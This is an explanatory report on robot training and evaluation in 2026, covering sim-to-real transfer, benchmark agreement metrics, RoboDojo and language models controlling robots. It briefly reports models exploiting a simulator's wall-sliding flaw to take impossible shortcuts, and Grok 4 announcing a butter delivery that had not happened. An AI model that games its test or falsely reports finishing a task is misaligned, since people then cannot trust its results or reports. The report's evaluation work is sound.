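Lee reports an explanation from Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, for why walking is easier to simulate than handling objects: "the floor doesn't do anything." A floor stays put however a robot steps on it. A hammer moves in the hand, so the simulator has to get the forces and friction between them right. If it is even slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that works only in simulation. Lee thinks most valuable physical work is more like hammering than walking. He extends the idea to office work, where other people are the hard part to simulate.

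The 2017 hammer experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks. Researchers tried to teach a simulated hand to hammer a nail, but according to Understanding AI, it failed when it was rewarded only for completing the task. Random movements almost never hammer in a nail, so there was no success to reinforce. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, the hand learned in 50 hours but used an awkward grip. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better technique in about six hours. The awkward grip probably would have failed on a real robot, partly because the simulator didn't model friction perfectly. But the hand also struggled to learn the task in simulation, and a more accurate simulator would not have solved that problem.

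Several groups have since successfully trained robots in simulation to handle objects in the real world. A team at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot movements in 94,200 environments. A model trained on this data could, for example, put an apple on a plate with a real arm. The team used only objects that simulators model well, such as rigid or hinged ones, and left cloth, rope, liquids and tight-fitting parts as open problems.

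*SimToolReal* (Kedia, Lum and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on simulated tools, each a random combination of a handle and a head, with varying sizes and weights. The policy's only goal was to pick up each object and move it to a series of random positions, which removed the need to design rewards for every tool. Random pushes on the objects encouraged it to grip firmly. It received the tool's position and a rough box around the part to hold, but no camera images, so differences between simulated and real images didn't matter. The paper tested the policy without further training in 120 real trials of 24 tasks, with tools ranging from markers to hammers. It did 37% better than methods that copied human hand movements or used a fixed grasp, and as well as specialist policies trained on one tool and task.

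In November, *SimDuoReal* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two hands. During training, the researchers often placed the target where only the other hand could reach it, and the policy learned to pass objects between hands. It succeeded in 61 of 80 real-world trials with objects it had not seen before, across barcode scanning, cleaning, cooking and fitting a peg into a hole. Eight months earlier, the Allen Institute team had listed tasks like the peg one as an open problem.

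These results show that hammering was a bad example of what simulation can't teach, at least by 2026, but not that a robot can learn a whole job in simulation. Kedia and colleagues took the path for each tool from a video of a person doing the task, and judged the robot by how closely the tool followed that path. In the real trials of the two-handed robot, an operator in a virtual reality headset moved virtual copies of the objects, and the robot made the real ones follow. The policies controlled the fingers, but people decided what should happen to the objects. A 76% success rate would also be too low for most paid work.

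Soft and wet objects still fit Lee's explanation. He mentions ropes, balloons and half-full glasses of wine, and the most impressive work with such things has relied on practice with real ones. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes a robot that spread peanut butter, washed a greasy pan and turned a sock inside out. The roboticist Benjie Holson had set these tasks as a challenge because they seemed beyond existing robots. The company adapted its general-purpose model to each task, using less than nine hours of data for most of them, and the robot succeeded 52% of the time on average. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that people teach such robots by operating them through a task hundreds of times, and that he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot could do with cameras and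 simple grippers.

Robots can learn to handle a soft object even if nobody can simulate it well. But people have to spend hours producing the data, and developers lose the speed of simulation, which helped walking progress so quickly.

### What real robots could do in 2026

In a February 2026 survey, Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them autonomously in normal use, regardless of the developers' methods.

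| Stage | Tasks | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Picking varied items in a warehouse; navigating underwater | Roboticists put warehouse reliability above 99% |
| Pilot | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food | Customers receive real deliveries, but only in small areas |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | A Figure robot sorted packages for an hour with a claimed 95% accuracy, four times slower than a worker |
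| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | One robot watered leaves and the floor as well as the soil |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | A robot held planks in place while a person drove the screws |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, compared with only one of the 11 that involved handling objects. Rivière and Denain's reasons include better transfer from simulation, a larger margin for error and the absence of contact forces. The one handling task was warehouse picking, where companies can design the surroundings to suit the robot. A company called DYNA also made the task easier for its laundry robot, which folded more than 850 napkins, all much the same shape, in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate. Physical Intelligence's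 robot, which folded a wider range of clothes, succeeded 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

The survey's main warning is that a robot's skills may not transfer from one real place or object to another. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing a task it had trained for in a setting it had trained in, so Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that it could do the same elsewhere. Folding laundry and tidying were partial exceptions, because Physical Intelligence had tested its robots in unfamiliar homes.

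Later evidence gives a more favorable picture of what robots can do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (September 2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. In November the best policy succeeded at least four times out of five on 43% of their tasks, up from 25% in August and 17% the August before. Some of Epoch AI's ratings are therefore probably out of date, most likely those for tasks that need precision, where Playground found no measurable progress in the year to August but a great deal since. However, a higher benchmark score alone would not move a task into the top row of the table, which Rivière and Denain reserve for tasks that robots already do commercially.

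## Simulated tests of robot arms compared with results on real robots

OpenAI compared seven policies for a single robot hand. There are now dozens of general-purpose robot policies, and real trials are slow because someone has to put every object back after each trial. Many researchers therefore compare policies in simulation and hope that the best ones there will also be the best on real robots. Several groups have checked this by testing policies both in simulation and on real robots. How well the results agree depends on how developers trained the policies and how closely the simulated tasks resemble the real ones.

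Most of the policies in these studies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

### Measuring agreement

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the simulated and real scores come to lying on a straight line. If x is a policy's simulated score, y is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies, then

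r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation (r) lies between -1 and 1. Like a high rank correlation, a high r doesn't rule out large overestimates of real performance. For the three imaginary policies from the rank correlation example (90%, 70% and 40% in simulation, but 50%, 30% and 10% in reality), r is 0.99.

Rank correlation, ρ, uses only the order. With n policies and no ties,

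ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a policy's simulated and real ranks.

Rank correlation doesn't account for how far apart the wrongly ordered policies are in real success rate. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) corrects for this. For each policy, researchers look at all the others that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and take the largest difference in real success rate. They then average these differences over all the policies, so 0 is the best possible result. If the real success rates are 50%, 30% and 10%, and the simulator swaps the top two, the largest violation is 0.2 for each of those two and 0 for the third, which gives an MMRV of 0.13. If the top two had succeeded in 50% and 49% of real trials, the same swap would give an MMRV of only 0.007, although the rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

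### Sliding along walls

Kadian and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory in 3D, built a virtual copy and tested nine navigation models in both. Each model had to drive a robot to a given point. With the simulator settings from a 2019 navigation contest, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. The simulator let a robot that hit a wall slide along it, and the models had learned to use this to take shortcuts through places a real robot couldn't enter. After the researchers turned off sliding and adjusted the simulated noise, the correlation rose to 0.84.

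The contest's ranking therefore gave little indication of which model would work best on a real robot. Unlike a policy trained only on real robots, the models had trained in the simulator and had plenty of opportunity to learn behavior that relied on its flaws.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tested policies of this second kind in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, using SIMPLER, a new set of simulated tests set in close copies of real scenes. The simulated results correlated strongly with real ones. But people had to build the copies, and Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RobotArena ∞* that SIMPLER includes only four scenes from Bridge, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations.

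Jangir and colleagues automated the process with software that takes a frame from a video of a robot, identifies the objects, generates 3D models of them and places them in a physics engine. They made 70 scenes from Bridge videos and found that every policy scored much lower on these than on their reproduction of SIMPLER's four scenes. They suspect that results on four selected scenes overstate what the policies can do. That is plausible, but models built from a single picture may also contain errors that make the task harder. Only a test on a real robot could separate the two explanations, and the team ran just one, in which three policies had to put a carrot on a plate. Two succeeded both in simulation and in reality, and the third failed in both.

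### LIBERO and its variants

A policy can score high on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks, without much general skill, because developers usually train it on LIBERO's demonstrations and then test it on the same tasks in nearly the same scenes. Several policies succeed more than 90% of the time.

In 2025 two groups tested robot-control policies on slightly altered versions of the LIBERO simulated benchmark. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Success rates fell from over 90% to 0% in some of these tests. The policies often repeated memorized movements, and still reached out and grasped after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues) found that modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position could lower success from 95%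 to below 30%. Rewording the instructions made little difference because the policies largely ignored them.

Neither group used a real robot, so the experiments don't measure a sim-to-real gap. They are still strong evidence against relying on LIBERO scores. A real kitchen differs from a LIBERO scene in lighting, camera position and objects all at once, and just one such change made some of these policies fail inside the simulator. The failures resemble those of Atari agents trained on only one version of a game.

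### When simulated rankings hold up

The best results come from studies that take policies trained on real data and test them in simulation, on similar tasks and with the same type of robot. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 230,000 virtual indoor environments and 130,000 object models to fill them. Its benchmark has eight types of task, including picking up an object, opening a drawer and finding something in another room. The simulated arm and cameras follow the setup used to record DROID, a large dataset of real robot movements, and the policies had no training on the benchmark.

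The team compared its simulated results with real results from RoboArena, a testing network that Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues launched in 2025. People with DROID-style robots set up scenes, run policies on the robots and judge how well each policy does. For picking up objects, simulated results had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 with results from 752 real trials. Correlations were also positive for opening and closing things, but these are less certain because they come from fewer real trials.

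The simulated rooms were not copies of the places where RoboArena's trials took place, so the high correlation for picking can't come from reproducing particular scenes. That makes it more useful than a correlation from a handful of careful replicas. But picking was an easy task. In simulation, a policy succeeded if it lifted the object one centimeter, while RoboArena's scores gave credit for partial success. The two scores can rank policies in the same order yet differ on how often each would do the job.

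Even the ranking of models can depend on details of the test. Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 succeeded 14 percentage points more often than its predecessor, π0, with some instructions, but the two were within one point of each other with verbs that were common in DROID. π0.5 usually grasped objects from above and did better with mugs and bowls, while CAP, a set of single-task models, favored grasps from the side and did better with bottles and apples. A test with more bottles would therefore make CAP look better.

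In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried more difficult objects, including a plush sloth the robot had to pack into a box and a rope it had to thread through a clip. They filmed a person handling each object, represented the object as many small masses connected by springs, and adjusted the springs until the model moved like the object in the video. They took the scene's appearance from a phone scan.

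They then tested four types of policy, trained only on real demonstrations, at several stages of training. Simulated and real success rates correlated strongly. On the two tasks where the team also tested a standard simulator, its results correlated less strongly with the real ones. When a policy improved in simulation, it generally improved on the robot too, so a developer could use the simulator to decide which version to keep. Both accurate physics and realistic images contributed to the agreement. But someone first has to film and scan the particular objects and workspace.

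In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared four methods of teaching robots from videos of people. They used each method to train one policy for simulation and another for a real arm, then tested both on four tasks. The simulated and real results had a Pearson correlation of 0.89, a rank correlation of 0.85 and an MMRV of 0.06.

These figures may overstate how well the simulator compares methods, because they pool all 16 combinations of method and task. In simulation, every method put a mug on a plate in more than half of its trials, but none fitted a ring onto a peg in more than about a third. If fitting the ring is also harder for real robots, the correlation will be high even if the simulated results don't show which method is best at either task.

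### Simulators that learn from video

Researchers can train a simulator instead of programming one. A trained simulator, called a world model, predicts what will happen next in an environment, given an action. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on DROID videos. To test a policy, they start with the opening camera images from a real RoboArena trial. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next images, and the policy reacts to those. This continues for 30 seconds of simulated time, and then OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the video from 0 to 5.

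The team produced 4,186 videos with eight policies. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena's results. Swapping one pair of neighbors in a ranking of eight would lower a perfect rank correlation to 0.976, so the two rankings were almost the same. The computation took the equivalent of 100 hours on one high-end graphics chip. Agreement improved as the team added trials, which suggests that a few generated videos would be a poor basis for choosing a policy.

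World models can simulate impossible events, such as an object vanishing from the gripper halfway through a task. A judge who checks only whether the robot finished would blame the policy for that error. Jeon and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o look for impossible events in the wrist camera's view and credit the policy for progress before the error. The world model was trained on data from the same type of robot and camera arrangement that it later simulated, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with a different robot.

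*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. The real tasks included routing a rope and sweeping up a pile of small objects, which are difficult to simulate with conventional physics. The model can generate more than ten minutes of stable video on one consumer graphics card. However, it first needs recordings of the robot interacting with such objects, so it reduces the need for real testing more than the need for real data.

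### RoboDojo

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, published a more demanding comparison in July 2026. RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, in five groups:

- *Generalization* (12 tasks) varies the background, lighting, clutter and objects.
- *Memory* (6 tasks) requires the robot to use something it saw earlier, for example by picking out an object that matches one which has disappeared down a conveyor belt.
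- *Long-horizon* (8 tasks) requires many steps in sequence, such as sorting objects into the right places.
- *Precision* (8 tasks) includes inserting tubes into narrow holes.
- *Open* (8 tasks) requires skills from the training data, but for goals that the training data did not include.

The researchers trained 30 policies on demonstrations of the tasks in the first four groups and tested most of them 150 times per task. They measured each policy's success rate and also gave it a score out of 100 that included credit for partial progress. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest average success rate, 8.8%. Expert human operators who controlled the simulated robot with virtual reality equipment succeeded 76% of the time, so impossible tasks do not explain most of the policies' failures.

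Scores in the generalization group fell sharply when the simulator randomized the lighting, background, objects and up to 25 items of clutter. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA fell from 22.0 in standard scenes to 1.6, π0.5 from 20.9 to 5.8, and Spatial Forcing, a modified version of π0.5, from 21.3 to 7.0. The three models scored almost equally in standard scenes, so tests in those scenes alone would not have shown that Spatial Forcing scored more than four times as high as Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA in randomized ones.

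RoboDojo also has 18 real tasks, six for each of three types of two-armed robot. The team retrained each policy on real demonstrations and gave it ten trials per task. Before each trial, an operator matched the scene to an image of the planned layout superimposed on live video. Three evaluators scored the recordings without knowing which policy they were watching. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its real trials, while human operators succeeded in all of theirs.

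π0.5 did better on the real robots than in simulation, where it succeeded 6.9% of the time, but the two sets contain different tasks, so this does not show that the simulator was harder than reality. The human results call for similar caution because operators controlled the real robots by moving a matching pair of arms, which may be easier than using virtual reality.

#### Do the two rankings agree?

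Chen and colleagues describe the simulated and real rankings as partly aligned but do not report a correlation. Their two results tables include ten policies that they tested in both settings, enough to calculate the correlation. The table below ranks these ten by average score. The ranks and squared differences are calculated from the published figures.

| Policy | Simulated score | Real score | Simulated rank | Real rank | Squared difference |
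|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.41 | 22.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 10.13 | 7.6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6.93 | 7.9 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| StarVLA-α | 6.40 | 4.1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 5.82 | 9.0 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| π0 | 3.48 | 5.8 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 2.85 | 5.9 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.48 | 12.0 | 8 | 2 | 36 |
| DM0 | 0.45 | 0.0 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.23 | 1.6 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

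The squared differences add up to 70, so the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 70) / (10 × 99) = 1 − 420/990 ≈ 0.58

The simulator identified the best policy and the two worst, but was unreliable about those in between. The policy that ranked second in simulation ranked fifth on real robots, where InternVLA-A1 ranked second.

The same figures give a Pearson correlation of about 0.70, but this drops to about 0.47 without π0.5, which is far ahead on the real robots. The MMRV, calculated from scores instead of success rates, is about 0.045, slightly better than the 0.06 in H2RBench, even though RoboDojo's rank correlation is much lower. Nine of the ten policies have real scores of 12 or less, so even a serious mistake in their order involves only a small difference in score. A low MMRV can therefore mean that the simulator ranks policies well, or just that most of the policies are about equally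 bad.

#### Why the correlation is lower

The most obvious reason is that the tasks differ. Chen and colleagues chose not to match the simulated and real tasks, because they wanted the real tests to cover difficulties that simulation handles poorly. Predicting real results from simulated scores is therefore harder in RoboDojo than in the picking comparison in MolmoSpaces, because a policy's average over one set of tasks has to predict its average over a different set, despite the sim-to-real gap.

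RoboDojo also trains its simulated and real policies separately. MolmoSpaces and RoboWorld tested policies in a simulator after training them on real data. In RoboDojo, the X-VLA tested in simulation and the X-VLA tested on a real robot share a starting model but had different final training. A model may learn well from one set of demonstrations and badly from the other. Testing on extra types of robot does not seem to explain the disagreement, since the rank correlation is only about 0.50 when the real results are limited to the type that the simulator models.

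Ten policies are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about -0.1 to 0.9, which includes both no relationship and a very strong one. InternVLA-A1 alone accounts for 36 of the 70 points in the sum, and leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.77. Its high rank on real robots came from only three tasks. It succeeded in 7 of 10 trials at stacking bowls, 4 at standing bottles upright and 2 at putting something in a safe, but in no trials of the other 15 tasks. InternVLA-A1 might have ranked lower if the designers had replaced bowl stacking with another task.

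Some policies were also nearly tied in the real tests. When the team repeated all the real tests for three policies, the overall scores had standard deviations of up to 1.2 points. GalaxeaVLA, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and X-VLA were within 1.4 points of one another, so a repeat could easily change their order. Some of the disagreement between simulated and real results would therefore also appear between two rounds of real tests.

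Ranking policies by how they perform in varied scenes might help predict their real results. Scores from the randomized scenes alone have a rank correlation of about 0.76 with the real results, compared with 0.70 for the standard scenes and 0.58 for all the simulated tasks together. This fits the evidence from LIBERO that familiar scenes reward memorization. But three of the ten policies have very close scores in the randomized scenes (0.33, 0.35 and 0.36), so the improvement could easily be chance.

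On real robots, DM0 often moved so erratically that the operators had to watch it closely or intervene, which would have been hard to foresee from any simulated score. In a simulator, such movements only lower the score, but a real arm can damage itself or hit someone.

### Success rates and new tasks

Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, tested a simulator that ranked policies correctly but predicted their success rates inaccurately. They reconstructed a robot's workspace from a short video and compared three policies in the simulated workspace and on the real robot. The two tasks were to put a block into a bowl and to put a banana and a peach on a plate.

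The simulator put the policies in the right order for both tasks, with an MMRV of 0 and Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Ordering three policies correctly is not very impressive, because a random guess would be right one time in six. Unlike OpenAI's simulator for its robot hand, this one underestimated success rates, by 7 to 14 percentage points, except for one weak policy whose simulated and real rates were the same on the fruit task. A company could correct for a known gap, but the exception suggests that the same correction would not suit every policy. The company would also need enough real trials to measure the gap, since with the study's 15 per policy and task, one more success changes the rate by almost seven points.

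A simulated test that ranks policies correctly, or accurately predicts their success rates on real robots, still does not show how they would do under other conditions. In the tests by Jangir and colleagues, π0 and X-VLA were the best policies on scenes from Bridge, a collection of robot videos that developers often use for training. All the policies did much worse on scenes from two other collections. On one of these, RoboVLM came first with 19%, while X-VLA scored 0%. All these tests were simulated, so a more realistic simulation of the Bridge scenes would not have predicted the change in order.

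RoboDojo's open tasks come closest to testing what a general-purpose robot would need, because a policy has to apply familiar skills to a new goal. Human operators succeeded at these tasks 80% of the time, while the best policy, π0.5, succeeded 1.7% of the time. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest average over all five groups of tasks but succeeded at the open tasks only 0.6% of the time. A developer could raise the average a lot by improving on the other four groups, without making the robot any better at tasks nobody had taught it. Robot policies have improved since July, so current ones may do better on the open tasks.

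## Language models put in control of robots

By November 2026, two general-purpose language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were the top-ranked robot controllers in Playground's index, ahead of every model designed for robots. A language model usually controls a robot in one of two ways. It takes camera images as input and chooses commands such as "drive forward half a meter", or it writes a program that moves the joints. Language models are trained mostly on text, images and software, so these tests can show whether skill gained on digital tasks transfers to physical ones. If it does, progress on digital benchmarks is also evidence about the physical tasks that some definitions of AGI include.

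### Delivering butter

The language models of 2025 controlled robots poorly even when the robot didn't have to grip anything. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested six models by having them use a small wheeled robot to bring someone butter. The team, from Andon Labs, chose a robot without arms so that the results would depend on planning and judgment. The robot's own software mapped the building and avoided obstacles. The model could drive, turn, take photographs, pick a destination on the map and exchange messages with people. Three people did the same tasks through a web page, using the same tools and without knowing the layout beforehand.

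Each model tried each task five times. The table shows the success rates of four of the models.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where to go | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
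| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of up to 4 meters | 40% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 95% |

Some failures were social. Grok 4, which averaged 23%, announced that the butter had arrived and drove back to its charger six seconds later. Other failures came from losing track of the robot's position. Claude Opus 4.1 tentatively identified the right bag, turned too far while trying to get a better view, and gave up with the words "I'm lost!" Sharrock and colleagues attributed its 60% for route planning to luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls until the robot happened to drift around the corner.

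Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for robotics, succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12. Sharrock and colleagues concluded that such training does little for practical intelligence. But the difference is small, and Google may have built Gemini ER 1.5 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model that responds about as fast. Robotics training could have improved a weaker model without making it as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

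### Programming a robot dog

Language models were already useful to people programming robots. In August 2025, Anthropic gave eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, a day to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team of four that could use Claude took about half as long as the team of four that couldn't, on the tasks both completed. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude abandoned the easiest connection method because of an incorrect claim online, and eventually needed a hint from the organizers. Because there were only two teams, differences between their members may explain some of the gap.

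Claude Opus 4.1 got stuck at the connection step and could not do the work alone. Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the same work in *Project Fetch*, a follow-up to the first experiment. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average to complete four tasks that had taken the human teams 361 and 181 minutes.

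The model still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball but could not control the push well enough to bring the ball back. The human teams had also failed to program this, although people using the manufacturer's controller could nudge the ball back by watching where it went and correcting each push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked.

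The twentyfold speedup was mainly in programming. The robot dog's built-in software kept it upright, and the tasks Claude finished quickly involved reading documentation, connecting sensors and detecting a ball in an image. These were digital tasks about a physical object, and skill at other digital tasks carried over to them easily.

### How much the controls matter

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in July with several ways of controlling each robot. Under direct control, the model chose every movement itself. It could also write a program to control the robot, train a new policy by reinforcement learning, or give instructions to a policy that someone else had trained.

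To test direct control of a robot arm, the team used simulated kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on a stove. The model received images and force readings, sent one movement command for the gripper, and then received new images. Claude Mythos Preview did best, completing 5.5% of 200 trials, and several models completed none. Newer models often reached or grasped the right object before failing.

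The researchers added a small red X to the gripper camera's picture. The model could move the X to get a description of what was at that point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and labeled outlines of the objects contained similar information but hardly helped. For models controlling walking robots, the most useful aid was a compass. Extra reasoning made little difference to most models' performance and sometimes made it worse.

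ARC Prize found that models that understood a game in ARC-AGI-3 usually played it about as efficiently as people. But a model controlling a robot arm could correctly identify the stove as the place for a plate and still be unable to tell how far away the plate was.

Berman and colleagues also paired the models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. The pairs succeeded far more often than the language models did when controlling the robot directly, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview lost points by overruling good suggestions. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete, several language models improved on its performance, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share of the trials. An ordinary LIBERO score would have shown that the language models hurt performance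 on tasks MolmoAct had practiced, but not that their general ability helped on unfamiliar ones.

Legged robots were harder to control. Keeping a humanoid upright would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced at most one every two and a half seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while a model chose its next command. Even then, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

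The team also ran a few trials with a real robot dog whose built-in software handled walking. The simulator seems to have predicted the kinds of mistakes in these trials fairly well, though there were too few to calculate a correlation. Both in simulation and with the real robot, models told to walk up to a table marked with a blue X often stopped too soon. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped it. All the models failed to complete a loop of the office corridors because they missed turns or acted as if they had made turns that they hadn't.

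### Real arms and a simulated humanoid

Results improved quickly in the autumn. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests models on real two-armed robots with a benchmark called Ember-0, which gives each model 30 trials at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials in November, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. With 480 trials per model, chance can't explain a difference that large.

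GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. These results are notable because a general-purpose model handled cloth and rope, which are hard to simulate, on a real robot. XDOF expects models to saturate Ember-0 soon.

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, had them control physical robot arms in its own laboratory in October and a simulated humanoid in November. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the second test, in which the robot had 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. A success scored 100, and partial progress earned part of that.

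GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0, Claude Fable 5.2 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol 53.7. Every model could walk a humanoid to a goal without disturbing the packages in the way. In July, no model could even get the same type of humanoid to stand, which shows how much depends on the controls. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

Success varied sharply by task. Those three tasks and the walking task account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 full successes, leaving 21 from the other 60 attempts. Across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. The piano and abacus tasks require the model to work out an answer and then press or slide something at a known place. Laundry has no fixed shape, and the robot has to get all of it through an opening.

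RoboColiseum, another simulated test, produced a similar split in results in October. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading language models beat policies designed for robots at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a specialized policy called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could evidently make the movement but had not inferred that the task required it.

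### Playground's index

Playground combines results from several robot benchmarks into one rating, much as chess ratings combine results against different opponents. If one controller's rating is d points higher than another's, the odds that it will get the better score on the same benchmark are

odds = 10^(d/400)

A lead of 120 points means odds of about 2 to 1, and a lead of 400 means 10 to 1. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2,051 on November 23, while π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, had about 1,250. Astra's lead of roughly 800 points means odds of 10², or 100 to 1.

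These are the odds of winning a comparison, so they don't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra can do 100 times as many tasks or is 100 times as likely to complete one. If one controller consistently succeeded 12% of the time and another 10%, the first would win every comparison and could gain an enormous lead, even though a customer would hardly notice the difference. Playground's headline finding, that relative capability rose more than ninefold in three months, refers to odds of this kind.

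On RoboDojo's real robots, the best language model fully completed about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each attempt took about 3 minutes and cost between $11 and $12 in computation. Counting failed attempts, that came to about 30 minutes and $115 for each completed task. Playground calculates that if progress since September continued for a year, the best system would complete nine in ten, at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would complete about a quarter. The faster projection relies on less than three months of data, and most of the gain came from two models released eight days apart.

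Playground also offers to evaluate developers' models, so it has a commercial interest in robot ratings and in the impression that the field is moving fast. That is a reason to compare its figures with results from elsewhere. The RoboDojo benchmark from Chen and colleagues also has a leaderboard for AI agents. According to 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97 there in October, well behind the 46.58 of WorldScape R²SI, Manifold AI's system for robots. That was a month before Playground ranked language models first and second. The RoboDojo scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra and include partial credit, so they neither confirm nor contradict the figure of one in ten.

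That figure is believable, though not especially impressive compared with π0.5, which succeeded in 12.8% of real RoboDojo trials in July. But π0.5 had trained on demonstrations of the tasks, and Playground's "hardest tasks" may be harder than RoboDojo's.

### A shift in a café

Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on November 28, tests whether a model can complete a whole job. Its designers used photographs and videos to recreate workplaces in simulation, with machines that respond as their manuals describe. A barcode scanner, for example, records an item only if its camera is pointing at the barcode. The model receives an order, such as a latte or a milk tea, and must choose the ingredients, equipment and steps. To prove that every job was possible, a reference agent with access to the simulator's internal data completed each one first.

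According to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, attempted 16 jobs by controlling a simulated two-armed robot, and none completed any. The designers then removed the robot's body and let the models move two free-floating grippers and a camera. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. Each model attempted each job only once, so the order of these three is uncertain. Still, Fable 5.2's rise from zero to five suggests that coordinating joints and a moving base was a large part of the difficulty for that model.

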